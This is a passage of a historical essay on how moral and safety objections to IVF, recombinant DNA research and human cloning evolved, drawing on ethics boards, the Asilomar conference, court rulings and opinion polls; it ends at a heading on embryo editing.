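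If the Board found this too negative, Kass's second choice was a moratorium on funding for clinical IVF until three conditions were met: animal studies had given more reassurance that the children would face no added risk, evidence had come in about results and costs abroad, and the government had clear guidelines on embryo transfer outside marriage. Only the first condition concerned safety.

### Ramsey's "not now, not ever"

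Ramsey told the Ethics Advisory Board that the United States should not allow IVF, "not now, not ever". He declined to say whether scientists had done enough animal work, because his opposition did not depend on it. He warned that federal money would deepen the national conflict over abortion and that IVF would always carry a risk of producing a damaged child. He also argued that IVF threatened marriage and the family by opening the way to hired wombs and designed descendants, and he feared that laboratories would eventually replace pregnancy.

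He wrote that "a small risk of grave induced injury is still a morally unacceptable risk." The damage might be as subtle as a few lost IQ points, which nobody would notice for ten or fifteen years. No amount of animal research could show that IVF met that standard, just as no painkiller could have met Condie's 1852 demand for "entire and invariable safety."

Yet Ramsey conceded that if doctors followed IVF children for five or ten years and found them normal in every respect, his safety argument would no longer count against further use of IVF. It would still apply to the trials that had produced the evidence. It was therefore an argument against starting IVF, and it would lose its force once other people had started and succeeded. His objections about family and manufacture would remain.

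Another theologian who wrote for the Board, Stanley Hauerwas, suspected that the safety argument was a substitute for a religious one. Ramsey had written earlier that God joined love and procreation, and that making life in a test tube separated them. Hauerwas thought Ramsey knew that this could not be a basis for public policy and so looked for secular equivalents in harm and consent. He also thought Ramsey had not shown that the possible harm made IVF inherently wrong. Hauerwas was guessing at Ramsey's motives, but the guess fits Ramsey's "not ever", which no argument about risk could support by itself.

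Sid Leiman, who gave the Board a Jewish perspective, supported federal funding, ideally once IVF carried no more risk than normal pregnancy and childbirth. Kass held almost exactly the same safety standard but advised against funding, so agreement on how safe IVF had to be did not settle what the government should do once it was safe.

### What the public thought in August 1978

Gallup polled Americans less than two weeks after Louise Brown's birth. It found that 60 percent favored IVF, 27 percent opposed it, and 53 percent said they would use it if they could not otherwise have a child. (Kiefer's later account for Gallup puts opposition at 28 percent.) Catholics favored IVF by 56 percent to 32 percent, although their church condemned it.

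The question's wording makes these numbers a poor measure of how many people had feared IVF before a healthy baby was born. Interviewers first explained that the embryo had grown inside the woman and the baby "was born like other babies". They then said that some people opposed the operation as "not natural", while others favored it because it let a couple have a child. They did not mention birth defects or discarded embryos. The question therefore measured the strength of one principled objection among people who had just heard about a healthy baby.

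Harris polled 1,501 women in the same week, and the Ethics Advisory Board reprinted the results beside Gallup's tables. The women approved of the procedure by 52 percent to 24. While 85 percent would have made it available to married couples who could not otherwise have children, only 22 percent would have offered it to infertile single women. When asked about timing, 63 percent would have prohibited it until further tests showed its effect on birth defects, 24 percent wanted it available at once, and 5 percent said it should never be available.

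Most of these women were conditional opponents, including some who approved of IVF in general, and one healthy baby had not satisfied them. Very few ruled it out for good. Harris listed "never" alongside "not sure", which suggests interviewers may not have offered it as a choice, so the true figure could be higher than 5 percent. Even so, many women who disapproved of IVF apparently did not want a permanent ban.

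Among the women who disapproved, 47 percent said the procedure was unnatural and 30 percent gave moral or religious reasons. In Walters's ranking of issues in the published debate, risk to the child came first and unnaturalness ninth. Writers who wanted to influence doctors and officials wrote mostly about danger, while members of the public who disapproved did so mostly on principle.

There is little evidence from before the birth. Robin Marantz Henig, a journalist who wrote a history of IVF, cites a 1969 Harris poll in which most Americans thought such techniques were against God's will. The poll asked a different question, about something nobody had yet done. If it was accurate, opinion shifted a good deal in nine years, but nobody can say how much of the shift came before July 1978 and how much came from photographs of the baby.

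Later accounts may also exaggerate the early hostility. Johnson (2011), in *Robert Edwards*, points out that most accounts of the discovery come from people who took part in it, and pioneers have reason to remember their opponents vividly. The Medical Research Council was friendlier at first than the usual story implies. It invited Edwards and Steptoe to join its new clinical research centre, and they competed for grants only because they preferred to stay with Cambridge. Some moral theologians defended IVF from early on. But professional criticism was strong enough to push Edwards into a deliberate campaign of public education. The hostility among doctors and funders was real, but there is little evidence that most of the public shared it by 1978. Simpson's account of religious opposition to chloroform should be discounted in a similar way.

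### Public money and church teaching

In May 1979 the Board concluded that the government could ethically fund IVF research under certain conditions. One was that doctors should transfer embryos only when the egg and sperm came from a married couple. No secretary of the department acted on the advice, and the Board ceased to exist in 1980. The rule requiring its approval stayed in force until Congress removed it in 1993, so researchers had no way to get approval during those years. In 1996 Congress passed the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, a budget provision that forbids federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, and it has renewed the ban every year since.

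American policy thus ended up close to Kass's first choice, with IVF legal and the government declining to pay for the research. By then, the policy had little to do with doubts about the children's health. The funding restriction survived because it protected embryos and spared objecting taxpayers from paying for the research, and neither reason weakened as clinics improved.

The Catholic Church has kept the broadest objection. Pope Pius XII condemned IVF in 1956, more than two decades before anyone succeeded at it. In 1987 the Vatican instruction *Donum Vitae* argued that IVF is wrong even when a married couple use their own egg and sperm and no embryo dies, because it separates conception from the sexual act. Improving the technique could not remove this objection. The Church still upholds the teaching, although American Catholics were already ignoring it in 1978.

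Protestant critics have mostly settled on a narrower objection. In June 2024 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution affirming every embryo's right to life. It urged members to use only reproductive technologies that respect that right and asked the government to restrain practices that do not, but it did not condemn IVF as such.

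Kass and Walters both noticed in 1978 that a different way of doing IVF could meet much of the Baptist objection. If doctors froze a woman's eggs and fertilized them one at a time, they would have few or no surplus embryos. Clinics mostly froze embryos instead, because for many years embryos survived freezing better than eggs did, and clinics now store hundreds of thousands of embryos. Walters also expected doctors to keep discarding embryos with genetic abnormalities, so changing the technique would reduce the dispute but not end it.

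### Alabama and Texas

In February 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos are children under a state wrongful death law. The plaintiffs were IVF patients, not opponents of IVF, and they sought damages because a hospital patient had accidentally destroyed their embryos.

The ruling built on an earlier decision by the same court. A lawyer writing for the Ethics Advisory Board in the late 1970s described that decision, which held that the wrongful death law existed to preserve human life, so parents could sue even if their child was never born alive. The lawyer thought parents probably could not use such laws for an embryo in a laboratory, because courts had so far required a fetus at a much later stage. The Alabama court eventually dropped that requirement.

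Several clinics in the state stopped treatment for fear of lawsuits. Within weeks the Republican legislature passed a law protecting IVF providers and patients from civil and criminal liability when embryos are destroyed. Legislators left in place the court's view that an embryo is a child, but made an exception for IVF, the practice most likely to destroy embryos.

In June 2026 delegates to the Texas Republican convention went further than the Southern Baptists had. Their platform listed IVF and commercial surrogacy among the "destructive practices" from which legislators should protect fetal life (Birenbaum, 2026, *Paxton breaks with Texas GOP's anti-IVF platform*). It also opposed public funding for IVF and called for rules against discarding embryos, "eugenic practices and commodification of human life". The last two concerns are close to Kass's and Ramsey's warnings in the 1970s.

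Days later Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general and the party's nominee for the US Senate, called himself "a strong supporter of IVF". He promised to cosponsor a bill that would deny funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, to any state that banned the treatment. His Democratic opponent had been attacking him over the platform. Because convention delegates answer to activists while a Senate candidate answers to the whole electorate, the split suggests that the objection has organised support among activists but lacks votes in the wider electorate.

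### An objection to one part of the practice

In May 2024, Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* asked separately about IVF and about destroying the frozen embryos it creates. The Harris poll had made nearly the same distinction 46 years earlier.

| | Harris, August 1978 (women only) | Gallup, May 2024 (all adults) |
|---|---|---|
| IVF itself | 52% approve, 24% disapprove | 82% morally acceptable, 10% morally wrong |
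| Discarding or destroying embryos | 45% would allow it, 40% would not | 49% morally acceptable, 43% morally wrong |

The surveys used different samples and questions, so small changes between them mean nothing. But disapproval of IVF fell by more than half, while opposition to discarding embryos hardly changed. Decades of healthy children seem to have weakened the feeling that IVF is unnatural, but they had no bearing on what an embryo is. The philosopher Samuel Gorovitz had already argued to the Board in the 1970s that society has to decide whether an embryo counts as a person, because research can't discover the answer.

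The public's principled objections to IVF have mostly narrowed to its treatment of embryos. Kass's worries about lineage have lost more support than his worries about embryos. Donated eggs, surrogate mothers and single parents using IVF are all familiar now, and few besides the Catholic Church and some conservative activists campaign against them.

Kass was arguing in 1971 that embryos might deserve protection, before the Supreme Court established a right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, so abortion politics did not create the embryo objection. The abortion conflict did give the objection an organized movement, the support of a political party and much of its influence over federal funding. Gallup found that 64 percent of Republicans favored legal protections for embryos and 73 percent of Democrats opposed them. Democrats blamed the Alabama decision on the Supreme Court's reversal of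 *Roe* in 2022, although the Alabama court had relied on the state's own wrongful death law.

The movement has not won much power over IVF itself. If 82 percent of Americans accept IVF and 43 percent think it wrong to destroy the embryos, at least a quarter must hold both views. Those people could support a law that protects embryos or one that protects clinics, depending on which a politician proposes. Alabama's legislators had to choose within weeks, and they protected the clinics.

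## Recombinant DNA and a debate confined to laboratory safety

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s researchers in California found that a certain enzyme cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. They could then attach a toad gene to a small ring of bacterial DNA and put the ring into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The bacterium copied the toad gene whenever it divided. Drug companies now make human insulin in a similar way.

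Unlike most critics of IVF, the first critics of recombinant DNA were doing the research themselves. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned to warn him against putting such a virus into a gut bacterium, and Berg postponed that part. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg had already heard broader doubts from Leon Kass, whom he met at a dinner party in 1970. The two later exchanged letters about the subject.

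In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine other scientists published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter about accidents. It asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The scientists admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They were conditional opponents, who wanted a moratorium only until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were ways to stop the molecules from spreading. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every researcher observed the moratorium.

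### What the scientists decided at Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center on the California coast to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which the organisers published that June, set out four levels of containment.

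| Level | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are predictable and small | Lab coats, no eating or smoking |
| Low | New organisms that are unlikely to be more dangerous than the old ones | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes a mist |
| Moderate | A real chance of producing a harmful organism | Gloves, air pressure that draws air inward, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
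| High | Possible severe harm to people or the environment | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of all air and waste |

The conference's main new idea was to use bacteria weakened so that they could not live outside the laboratory, which would make people safer even if someone made a mistake. The participants also agreed to postpone some experiments, such as copying toxin genes or the DNA of very dangerous germs.

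The scientists had almost no data, and several of them changed sides. James Watson had signed the 1974 letter but later called for an end to the moratorium, and the biochemist Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in six months. The virologist Andrew Lewis wanted stricter rules than the rest of his working group. Only four or five people voted against the final statement.

The organisers had kept several subjects off the agenda, including biological weapons. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), they knew that many of the scientists worried about these weapons, but they expected the topic to cause alarm. They said that the 1972 treaty banning such weapons already dealt with the issue. The Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty, was planning secret weapons work with recombinant DNA techniques.

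The organisers also left out the genetic engineering of human beings and the question of who would own and profit from the technology. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic method three months earlier. The method's inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed the 1974 letter and came to Asilomar. On the third day, copies of an open letter from Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, were passed round the room. The group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Participants never formally discussed the letter.

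### Sinsheimer, Chargaff and the mayor of Cambridge

Robert Sinsheimer, head of biology at the California Institute of Technology, was one of the more cautious scientists at Asilomar. In the 1960s he had hoped that genetics would help the "losers" in nature's "genetic lottery". By 1975 he was asking whether people wanted to take responsibility for life on the planet and develop new living forms for their own purposes. The President's Commission quoted this passage in *Splicing Life* (1982). He thought there could be "unwanted knowledge". Better containment would not have resolved his concern, because a safe and effective method would have given people even more power over evolution.

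Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist at Columbia University, raised both kinds of objection. His warning that "you cannot recall a new form of life" expressed a fear of an unusually serious accident. He also asked whether anyone had the right to overrule millions of years of evolutionary wisdom to satisfy a few scientists' curiosity. The President's Commission, a federal panel on medical ethics, later replied that evolution has no plan and so can't be wise, and that a trait that helps a species survive in one period may kill it in another. Others pointed out that bacteria sometimes exchange genes across species without human help. Sinsheimer answered that a rare natural event might still cause trouble if people made it common.

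The public argument began in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University planned a special laboratory for the work. In June 1976 the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called hearings, where he told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations (transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, 1976). He warned of an incurable disease or even a monster, doubted that the researchers were thinking about mankind, and suspected that they did the work for the thrill. The Harvard Crimson's *Town-gown relations* divided the critics in much the same way, into those who feared dangerous organisms and those who saw the research as a first step toward genetic engineering.

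| | Feared an accident | Objected to the power, or to who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Berg's committee | Yes | Not in its 1974 letter |
| Sinsheimer | Yes | Yes, to taking charge of evolution |
| Chargaff | Yes | Yes, to overruling evolution |
| Science for the People | Yes | Yes, to scientists regulating themselves |
| Vellucci | Yes | Yes, to researchers pursuing their own excitement |

In July the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment. Science for the People wanted a national moratorium, and its *Current Opinion* (1976) set three conditions for ending it: democratic procedures for making decisions, work on alternative techniques that did not create novel microbes, and a new assessment of the risks, which was the only condition that new safety data could have met.

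The council appointed a review board of nine residents, none of them working researchers in the field, and asked whether the proposed research might harm public health. The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it decided unanimously that the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci proposed a complete ban. When that failed, he voted with everyone else for the board's rules.

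The board had no mandate to consider Vellucci's monster, or whether anyone should be redesigning living things. But it partly answered the complaint that scientists were deciding for everybody else, because nine laypeople had made the judgment and elected councillors had turned it into law. The opponents therefore won some of the representation demanded in a slogan recalled in Cambridge Day, "No recombination without representation".

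### How the risk estimates fell

For an accident to become an epidemic, an altered bacterium had to escape, survive outside the laboratory, make something harmful or pass its inserted gene to a hardier microbe, and then spread between people. If each of these four steps had a one-in-a-thousand chance of following the one before, the chance of all four happening would be one in a trillion. Nobody knew the real probabilities in 1975, but over the next few years scientists learned something about most of the steps.

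Survival was the easiest to test. Most researchers used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which had been grown in laboratories since the 1920s. British bacteriologists presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass genes to other gut bacteria. In experiments published later that year, volunteers swallowed K-12 and it soon disappeared from their bodies. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama who had at first wanted tighter restrictions than Berg's, then bred a version so weak that it was hard to grow even in a laboratory. In April 1977 he wrote to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to say that he no longer thought experiments with K-12 were dangerous.

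In June 1977 infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that *E. coli* K-12 could not become an epidemic germ because it lacked too many of the necessary traits. That same year biologists discovered that most animal genes are interrupted by stretches of DNA that the cell has to edit out. Bacteria can't do this editing, so an animal gene copied straight into *E. coli* would usually produce nothing useful or harmful. In 1979 NIH scientists reported that, in tests on mice, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumor virus were far less infectious than the virus itself.

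The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that these findings did not justify all the confidence that followed. The Falmouth meeting had dealt mainly with whether K-12 itself could cause an epidemic. Some participants wrote to the NIH that the meeting had not settled whether K-12 might pass dangerous genes to other bacteria. Wright also thought that commercial competition and scientists' fear of legislation had hurried the change. She seems right about the pace, but decades of use have supported the low estimates of risk for ordinary laboratory work.

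The NIH had issued its first guidelines in June 1976, based largely on Asilomar. Universities had to follow them to keep their federal money, and companies complied voluntarily. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981, dates the first real relaxation to the end of 1978, when the agency lowered the containment levels and exempted some experiments. In January 1980 it moved most work with E. coli K-12 to the lowest level. By 1982 the burden of proof had shifted from researchers, who once had to show that a typical experiment was safe, to anyone who thought it dangerous.

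By then the President's Commission had found no physical injury from an organism made with recombinant DNA, and most molecular biologists said the early fears had been exaggerated. The profession that had raised the reliability objection no longer believed it, which settled the matter for most laboratory research. A few scientists still disagreed. In 1982 the NIH's advisory committee decided to keep the guidelines compulsory, partly because some members expected states and towns to write harsher rules if the federal government withdrew.

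### The scientists leave the coalition

Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, none of which passed. One, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have created a national commission with a majority of lay members. Scientists lobbied hard against it, and Kennedy dropped the bill in September 1977, citing new evidence that the risks were smaller.

Several of the lobbyists had helped to raise the alarm in the first place. According to Distillations, Berg told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", and Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Berg was consistent, since he had asked for a pause until scientists understood the hazards, but Watson had stopped supporting the pause before most of the evidence came in.

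Without the scientists, the remaining critics lost most of their technical authority. Sinsheimer and Chargaff kept their reservations, but neither had a large organisation behind him. In 1985 Sinsheimer convened one of the first meetings to plan the sequencing of the human genome, so his doubts about pursuing some kinds of knowledge had not turned him against genetics.

The argument about money grew as companies began to use the technique. In 1980 the Cambridge council revived its review board to study commercial manufacture, McKibben (1980) reported in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*. The next year, residents near Harvard's medical school in Boston called its researchers "puppets of the profit motive", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Boston Residents Blast DNA Research*. Several towns in the area then passed ordinances on commercial use, but these regulated safety,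 not profits. Cambridge's rules did not keep the industry away, and the city is now one of the world's biggest centers of biotechnology.

### The clergy's letter and *Splicing Life*

In June 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that an inventor could patent a living bacterium. Four days later the heads of three national religious associations (Protestant, Jewish and Catholic) wrote an open letter warning of "a new era of fundamental danger". Some of their worries were about reliability, such as whether anyone could recall an organism after its release. They also asked who would control the technology, objected to leaving it to for-profit companies, and warned against "those who would play God".

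The President's Commission took up the letter and studied the use of genetic engineering on people. It excluded laboratory hazards because other bodies were dealing with them, so its scope was roughly the opposite of Asilomar's. In *Splicing Life*, published in November 1982, the commission found no reason to call any current or planned form of genetic engineering wrong in itself. It wanted close scrutiny of changes that children would inherit and of attempts to improve healthy people, and it recommended a permanent oversight body that scientists would not dominate.

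The commission reached this conclusion by examining what "playing God" could mean. It argued that an objection to interfering with nature would also apply to eyeglasses, and an objection to crossing the boundaries between species would also apply to mules. It decided that the most reasonable interpretation was a warning that people know too little to foresee the consequences of what they do. That interpretation turns an objection of principle into one about reliability, which more knowledge could answer. The commission did leave one question of principle open, saying that mixing human and animal genes might be wrong in itself and that the issue deserved serious study.

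The clergy's objections continued after the report. A poll at the time found that Americans favored restraining research in only one field, the creation of new life forms, though the commission noted that nobody knew what respondents took the phrase to mean. In June 1983 about 60 Christian leaders asked Congress to ban changes to the human germline, the sperm, eggs and embryos through which people pass on their genes. The signers ranged from the conservative Jerry Falwell to the left-wing Jim Wallis, according to Christianity Today's *Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering*. The Washington Post's *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes* (1983) reported about 75 signers and a resolution covering all engineering of human genes, including cures. The difference in scope matters because many people who oppose redesigning future generations would accept a treatment that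 affects only the patient.

Congress passed no ban. But the NIH committee began to review proposals for gene therapy, and in 1985 it announced that it would not consider any that altered the germline. That restriction mattered far more once scientists could edit the genes of embryos. The objection to inherited changes therefore kept some legal force, unlike the objection to genetic engineering in general, which had almost none.

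### Evans on means and ends

The sociologist John H. Evans argues in *Playing God?* (2002) that public debate over human genetic engineering became "thinner" between the late 1950s and 1995. In a thick debate, people argue about which goals are worth pursuing and whether a method is consistent with them, whereas in a thin one they take a few goals for granted, such as relieving suffering and respecting patients' choices, and argue about the most effective way to reach them.

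Evans studied whom writers on the subject cited, and explained the change as a contest between professions. In the 1960s some geneticists wrote openly about improving the human species, and theologians such as Paul Ramsey challenged them. The theologians also alarmed the public, and legislators began to consider restrictions. Scientists responded by promising to limit their work to treating disease and by supporting government advisory commissions, which had little power to regulate. The commissions needed arguments that officials could apply to everyone, and a new profession, bioethics, supplied them. Evans sees *Splicing Life* as the high point of this process. In an early summary of the research, he reported that secular arguments about duty had declined along with religious ones.

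The commission's handling of "playing God" fits this account well, but if the debate was thin by 1982, the theologians were partly responsible. The commission had asked the three religious organizations to name scholars who could explain the theology. None of these scholars said gene splicing was wrong in itself, and all thought people had a duty to use their abilities for human benefit.

Wolpe (2003), in *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*, admired the book but thought that Evans's argument depended partly on how he defined bioethicists. Evans did not count people who argued about ultimate ends, which excluded Ramsey and Kass. Yet most bioethicists regard Ramsey as a founder of the field, and Kass chaired a president's bioethics council. Wolpe added that bioethicists argue about ends constantly in books and newspapers. He suggested that a government commission may be the wrong place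 to settle the purpose of life in a democracy whose citizens disagree about it.

In a 2003 review also titled *Playing God?*, Juho Ritola criticized Evans for tending to equate thick arguments with judging an act by its nature, and thin ones with judging it by its results. Someone who cares only about results, he objected, can still argue about which results are worth wanting. Ritola also thought that critics had never given "playing God" a usable meaning, so scientists could hardly be blamed for failing to answer the charge.

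These objections weaken Evans's account of motives more than his description of official debate. Kass and Ramsey went on publishing, but an official deciding whether to approve an experiment had rules about containment and consent, and none about whether its goal was good.

### Asilomar after fifty years

Asilomar's defenders say that its organisers chose a question they could answer. The scientists had three and a half days, and they were still arguing about containment at lunchtime on the last day. If they had also tried to settle weapons, patents and the future of the species, they would probably have gone home with no rules. Laboratories in many countries adopted containment rules of this kind and could loosen them as evidence came in. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, cite the early NIH guidelines as proof that scientists can regulate themselves.

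Critics reply that choosing the question also determined who was qualified to answer it. Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the Cambridge review board, described in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) how the scientists turned a dispute about the purposes and control of research into a technical problem about hazards. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), written for the anniversary of Asilomar, Hurlbut wrote that the meeting's real legacy was its approach to self-regulation, and that people now treat the meeting as a near-mythical model of scientists governing themselves and securing public trust.

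Both sides have a point. A meeting about containment needed experts in containment, and nobody was obliged to solve every problem in one week. But no meeting of similar standing later took up the other questions. The government studied human genetic engineering only after the clergy asked it to, five years after the meeting. By then companies had formed, the Supreme Court had allowed patents on living things, and most of the scientists who had called for caution had gone back to work.

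In February 2025 about 300 people gathered at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary, under the title "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". This time the organisers invited ethicists, social scientists and other outsiders as well as biologists, and put biological weapons on the programme.

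## Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Human cloning would produce a child with nearly the same genes as another person, living or dead. Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo in a way the resulting child can pass on to descendants. Nobody has shown that either is safe for the child. Opponents of cloning and heritable editing can therefore still argue that the technology is not yet safe, as most official bodies have, whereas critics of IVF and recombinant DNA had to decide what to say once the danger seemed smaller.

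### One lamb from 277 eggs

In February 1997 a British newspaper reported that Ian Wilmut and his colleagues at the Roslin Institute in Scotland had cloned a sheep from an adult sheep's cell. The clone, Dolly, was already seven months old.

The Roslin team used nuclear transfer. They replaced the nucleus of an unfertilized egg, which holds nearly all the egg's DNA, with the nucleus of an ordinary body cell from the animal they wanted to copy. In this method, a chemical or an electric current makes the egg start dividing, and the embryo then goes into a surrogate mother. *The Ethics of Cloning* (Kass, 2001) reports that the team put nuclei into 277 eggs, transferred 29 embryos and got one live lamb. Scientists suspected that the new nucleus caused the failures. An egg's own nucleus has months or years to prepare for development, while a transferred one has to reset itself within hours.

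By 2002 researchers had cloned at least seven kinds of mammal, but no primates. More than 90 percent of attempts to start a pregnancy failed, and many of the animals that survived birth had deformities or fell ill later. Results since then have been mixed. In 2016 four sheep cloned from the same cells as Dolly were ageing normally, so a clone that survives infancy can apparently live an ordinary life. In 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced two healthy cloned macaques, from 79 embryos made with cells from a fetus. When they used cells from adults, 181 embryos produced two babies, and both soon died. In 2024 researchers in China reported a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years. They had made 113 embryos and transferred 11, and no other clone survived.

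Mu-ming Poo, one of the Shanghai scientists, said in 2018 that the technical barrier to cloning humans had fallen, but that the team had no intention of trying. The reliability objection to cloning a child is still far from answered, because the risks have to be compared with those of a normal pregnancy.

### Agreement on safety in 1997

Within days of the news about Dolly, President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel of outside experts, ninety days to study the subject. The panel heard from Jewish, Catholic, Protestant and Islamic thinkers. Some thought cloning a child was wrong in itself, while others could imagine circumstances that would justify it.

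*Recommendations of the Commission* (1997) separated the safety objections to cloning from the moral ones. The panel agreed that nobody should try to clone a child, because the technique was "not safe to use in humans at this time". It reported that ethical and religious traditions were divided on many of the moral issues. It thought that psychological harm to the child or damage to society's values might justify a future ban, but it called these harms more speculative and wanted the country to discuss them first.

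The panel therefore recommended a moratorium. Congress would make cloning a child illegal, but the law would expire after three to five years unless renewed. Before it expired, an oversight body would report on the science and the ethics. Under a draft of Clinton's bill in the files of the Domestic Policy Council, the panel would advise after four and a half years on whether to continue the ban.

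Baptist Press, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that the panel had aimed for "the common ground of safety concerns". This is close to what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, and some people objected at once. Pat Mooney, who ran a campaign group now called the ETC Group, complained that the panel had sidestepped the hard ethical questions and reduced a broad moral debate to one about safety. That was a little unfair, since the panel described the other objections at length and asked the government to encourage debate about them. But safety was the only reason for the ban that the panel had agreed on, so if cloning had become safe by 2002, Congress would have had to decide whether to renew the ban with no agreed reason left.

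### Kass and the President's Council

In June 2001 Kass testified to a committee of the House of Representatives in favor of a permanent ban on all human cloning. He offered four arguments:

- Cloning would be an unethical experiment on the child. Since the first attempts would probably produce dead or damaged children, nobody could ethically find out whether it worked.
- It would confuse the child's identity. A clone would be the twin of its own parent, or of somebody else whose life people already knew, and they would always compare the two.
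- It would turn having children into manufacture, because adults would choose a child's entire genetic makeup in advance. Kass considered this dehumanizing "no matter how good the product".
- It would make parents despots. People who conceive a child normally accept whatever child arrives, whereas people who clone a basketball star presumably expect basketball.

Only the first argument concerns reliability. Kass led with it because he wanted votes, although he had called safety a distraction in the debate over IVF and still thought other problems were deeper. He was frank about the safety coalition he was trying to lead. He listed reasons that other opponents gave, including unequal access, wasted embryos and "playing God", and then told the committee, "But never mind why". What mattered to him was that most Americans opposed cloning.

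Kass soon became chairman of a new presidential panel, the President's Council on Bioethics, which published *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002). The Council agreed with the 1997 panel that cloning a child would be extremely unsafe, but denied that this was "a merely temporary objection". Making cloning safer for humans would eventually require experiments on humans, and the Council considered those experiments unacceptable in themselves.

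That argument is stronger than "not yet" because animal research can never fully answer it. But like Ramsey's argument against IVF, it would lose its force once someone else had run the trials and the children were healthy.

The Council's objections went beyond safety. Its executive director explained in the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's *To Clone or Not to Clone* that the report deliberately assumed cloning might succeed, to reach moral questions that would not change with the technology. The members named five worries: the child's identity, manufacture, eugenics (trying to improve the human stock by controlling who is born), confused family relations and the effect on society. They gave these different weights but unanimously recommended a permanent ban.

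### Why Congress passed nothing

Nearly everybody in Congress opposed cloning a child, but Congress failed to ban it. In 1998 a Democratic bill would have banned transferring a cloned embryo to a woman's womb while letting scientists make cloned embryos for research. A Republican bill would have banned making cloned embryos at all. Opponents of abortion could not support the first bill because it allowed research that would destroy embryos. Scientists and biotechnology companies fought the second, and neither bill became law.

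In July 2001 the House passed the strict ban that Kass wanted, but the Senate never did. His own Council split in 2002 over cloning embryos for research, with ten members wanting a four-year moratorium and seven wanting to allow it under regulation. Countries negotiating a United Nations treaty against human cloning had the same dispute, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration instead.

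Many states and dozens of countries ban cloning a child. Opponents overwhelmingly agreed that it should not happen, but they failed to get a federal ban because some of them also objected on principle to destroying any embryo. Agreement on safety could keep them united only until someone had to specify exactly what would be illegal.

### Cloned animals as a test

No one can observe how people would react to safe human cloning. The closest evidence comes from animal cloning, which now works well enough to sell.

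In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that meat and milk from cloned cattle, pigs and goats, and from their offspring, were as safe as food from other animals. Breeders mostly use clones as breeding stock, but pet owners now buy clones too. ViaGen, a Texas company, charges about $50,000 to clone a dog, and the singer Barbra Streisand said in 2018 that two of her dogs were clones. By 2022 laboratories and companies had cloned more than 1,500 dogs.

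European scientists also found no sign that food from clones was less safe, although they warned that many clones suffered from poor health. In 2015 the European Parliament nevertheless voted 529 to 120 to ban the cloning of farm animals, along with food from clones and their descendants. National governments did not agree, so the proposal never became law. Some of the opposition to cloning was about reliability, since better technique would spare animals suffering. That explains the vote on descendants less well, because they are conceived in the usual way and are generally healthy. A ban on eating them makes sense mainly as a way to discourage cloning.

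American opinion on cloning has hardly changed. Gallup has asked whether cloning animals and cloning humans are morally acceptable in most years since 2001, and acceptance of both peaked in 2018.

| | May 2001 | May 2018 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning animals: morally acceptable | 31% | 40% | 27% |
| Cloning animals: morally wrong | 63% | 57% | 64% |
| Cloning humans: morally acceptable | 7% | 16% | 9% |
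| Cloning humans: morally wrong | 88% | 81% | 86% |

In those 25 years animal cloning went from a laboratory feat to a small industry, but about as many Americans think it is wrong as before. This doesn't fit the common story that fears fade after a technology succeeds. In an older Gallup question, 15 percent favored cloning pets and 82 percent opposed it. The trade grew anyway, because it needs only a few rich customers and no law forbids it.

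The poll is a limited test. Gallup doesn't ask for reasons, so the results don't distinguish people who think cloning is cruel from those who think it is unnatural. Many respondents may not know that the animal cloning industry exists. Cloned cows also don't benefit anyone in the way that IVF benefited infertile couples after Louise Brown's birth.

### Conditions for editing an embryo

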